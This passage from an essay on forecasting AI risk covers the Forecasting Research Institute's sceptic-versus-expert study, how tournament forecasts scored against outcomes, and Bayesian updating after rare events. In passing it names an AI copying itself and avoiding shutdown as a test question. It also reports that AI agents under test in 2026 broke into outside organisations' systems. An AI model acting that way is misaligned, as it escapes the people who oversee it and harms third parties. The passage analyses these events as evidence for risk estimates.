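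The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 to test whether participants had not talked for long enough. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. The concerned experts came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

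The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

This small convergence was not all due to debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain their remaining disagreement.

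The main reason seems to be that they started from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. These resemble the classes that gave such different estimates when we applied Laplace's rule, and more discussion could not show which was right. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

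The institute asked both groups to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds once answered. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

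Karger's figures for the sceptics show why the expected change was so small. They gave this finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For their beliefs to be consistent, the opposite answer must lower the estimate slightly:

(0.1% − 1% × 1%) ÷ 99% = 0.09%.

A sceptic was 99% sure that the answer would be negative, which would move her estimate from 0.1% to 0.09%. People learn very little from seeing nothing happen if they already expected that. The concerned group would learn more from a negative answer, because it would mean that years of progress had not produced the abilities they feared.

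The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would lead to at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. They disagreed mainly about timing. The sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

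### How the forecasts have scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and domain experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, however. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what actually happened, from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

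| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

It is hard to say how much these four results should count against the superforecasters. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one. But all four may reflect a single surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. In that case, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to one.

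The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecasts for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $4.50 per kilogram for the superforecasters and $3.50 for the experts, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts were less accurate on both questions. If forecasters generally underrated new technologies, these forecasts should have been too pessimistic.

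Simple methods based on the past did surprisingly well. The institute compared participants' forecasts with those of two formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The typical participant beat neither. The group's median was much more accurate than a typical participant and may have slightly outperformed the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. The institute attributes the formulas' success partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur.

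A forecaster who assumed that AI systems' test scores would stay the same would have been badly wrong, while one who extended a rising trend could have expected much of the improvement. Both would have been using past data, so someone who thinks base rates failed to predict recent progress in AI should say whether she means the frequency of past breakthroughs or the trend in test scores.

In 2026 the institute reported that experts on its newer panels also appeared to be underestimating AI. They had forecast that AI would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but it scored 33%. The comparison is rough because the 33% comes from only one set of problems.

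Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, moved in the other direction, with the median date for "weakly general AI" becoming later between 2025 and 2026. Some of this shift is automatic, because each year without such a system rules out the earliest dates. If someone thought in January 2025 that the system was equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten years, her median would be the end of 2029. After one more year without it, her median would be the middle of 2030, even if she had learned nothing else. A later median can also mean that people had expected too much from recent progress. The question has not resolved, so nobody can yet measure how far off either median was.

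### From test scores to catastrophes

Superforecasters gave only a 10% chance to advances that later happened, which is indirect evidence that their estimate of extinction risk is also too low. Anyone can check the trend in test scores every few months, and forecasts about them resolve. By contrast, no AI catastrophe has happened, and none of the long-term forecasts about one have resolved.

Errors in forecasting AI progress affect risk estimates by changing when AI is expected to arrive. The sceptics in the 2023 study already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Raising this to 100% would increase their estimated risk of catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%, if the chance of harm after arrival stayed the same. Earlier arrival could raise the risk by more, because it leaves more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong and less time to prepare. A sceptic who had counted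 on decades of preparation should therefore increase their estimate by more.

The errors might also have a common cause. Someone who assumes that the world changes slowly will tend to underestimate both test scores and the risk of sudden disaster. If so, participants who made better short-term forecasts should have been more worried about the long term. The institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. However, it measured accuracy over all 38 questions, including those about hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so it could have missed a link between accuracy on the AI questions and worry about AI.

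Past forecasts of rare attacks offer a closer comparison. Clancy discusses a 2014 project in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. He added up their probabilities and got 2.75 expected attacks, or between 1.23 and 5.4 using their lowest and highest estimates. Apparently only one occurred. Clancy takes this as slight evidence that experts on catastrophes are too pessimistic. The evidence is weak because, if attacks occur independently, there is a 24% chance of seeing one or none even when the true expected number is 2.75.

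Clancy gives two other reasons for preferring the superforecasters' numbers, at least for biological risks. People who were more worried about AI were also more worried about asteroids and volcanoes, which have almost nothing to do with AI. The most worried third put the chance that natural events would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% for the least worried third. This suggests that general pessimism affects some forecasts. He also thinks pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, whereas superforecasters get regular feedback that would expose excessive optimism.

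His other reason is that participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting one another. They are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they could predict each other's answers well without knowing more about AI.

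Clancy was writing before the 2025 results, which weaken the case for trusting superforecasters on AI progress. Those results do not show which group is right about catastrophe, and even waiting until 2100 might not settle it. A forecast of a 0.38% chance of extinction implies a 99.62% chance of survival, and a forecast of 3% implies 97%. If humanity survives, that would therefore favour the lower forecast by only 1.03 to one. Someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible would then be 50.7% confident in the lower one.

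Human extinction would be evidence favouring the higher forecast by about eight to one, but nobody would be alive to score the forecasts. Forecasters therefore have to learn from events much less severe than a catastrophe.

### When a count of zero becomes one

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. These were the first reported break-ins of this kind, so the count for this type of event is no longer zero.

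Suppose testers had run 999 comparable tests without a break-in, and then one happened in the thousandth. The table gives the estimated chance of a break-in on the next test, before and after that first break-in.

| Method | After 999 clean tests | After one break-in in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain frequency | 0 | 0.10% |
| Laplace's rule | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.05% | 0.15% |
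| Laplace, with half the initial weight on "never" | 0.0001% | 0.20% |
| First-trial probability of 1/10,000 (one virtual success) | 0.009% | 0.018% |
| Walley's interval with s = 2 | 0 to 0.20% | 0.10% to 0.30% |

Laplace's rule starts with one imaginary occurrence, so adding the break-in doubles its estimate. The Jeffreys prior starts with half an occurrence, so its estimate triples. The estimate of someone who had thought that break-ins might be impossible rises the most, about 2,000-fold, because a single break-in rules out that possibility. Her estimate now matches the one from Laplace's rule, although it was far lower before. Most of the methods also give closer estimates than before, since an actual occurrence reduces the influence of the prior.

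A real estimate would be harder to make. Tests differ in how capable the agents are and how securely the testers confine them, so the thousand tests are not exchangeable. If many agents take part in one attack, the attack should probably count as one occurrence, because the agents did not act independently. Testers will also improve their safeguards after a break-in, which could make the next one less likely than the calculated probability, while more capable agents could make it more likely.

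The same thousand tests include no catastrophes, so the count for catastrophe goes from 0 in 999 to 0 in 1,000. Taken literally, Laplace's rule would even lower the estimated chance of a catastrophe on the next test, from 1/1,001 to 1/1,002. It would be odd to feel safer after a break-in, but the formula doesn't account for the fact that a break-in could be a step towards something worse.

An analyst can include that information by estimating the steps separately. Suppose she thinks an AI catastrophe would have to begin with a break-in, and that each break-in has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. If she uses Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of a break-in, her estimate of the catastrophe risk per test rises from about one in ten million before the incident to about one in five million after it. The harmless outcome of this break-in is also evidence about the later steps,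 but a single case lowers her estimate for them only from one in 10,000 to one in 10,001.

How much a forecaster should change her estimate therefore depends on why it was low. If she had assumed that AI agents would never break into systems without permission, she has lost her main reason for confidence. If she had relied on the difficulty of killing people scattered across deserts, islands and forests, the break-in gives her much less reason to change her estimate.
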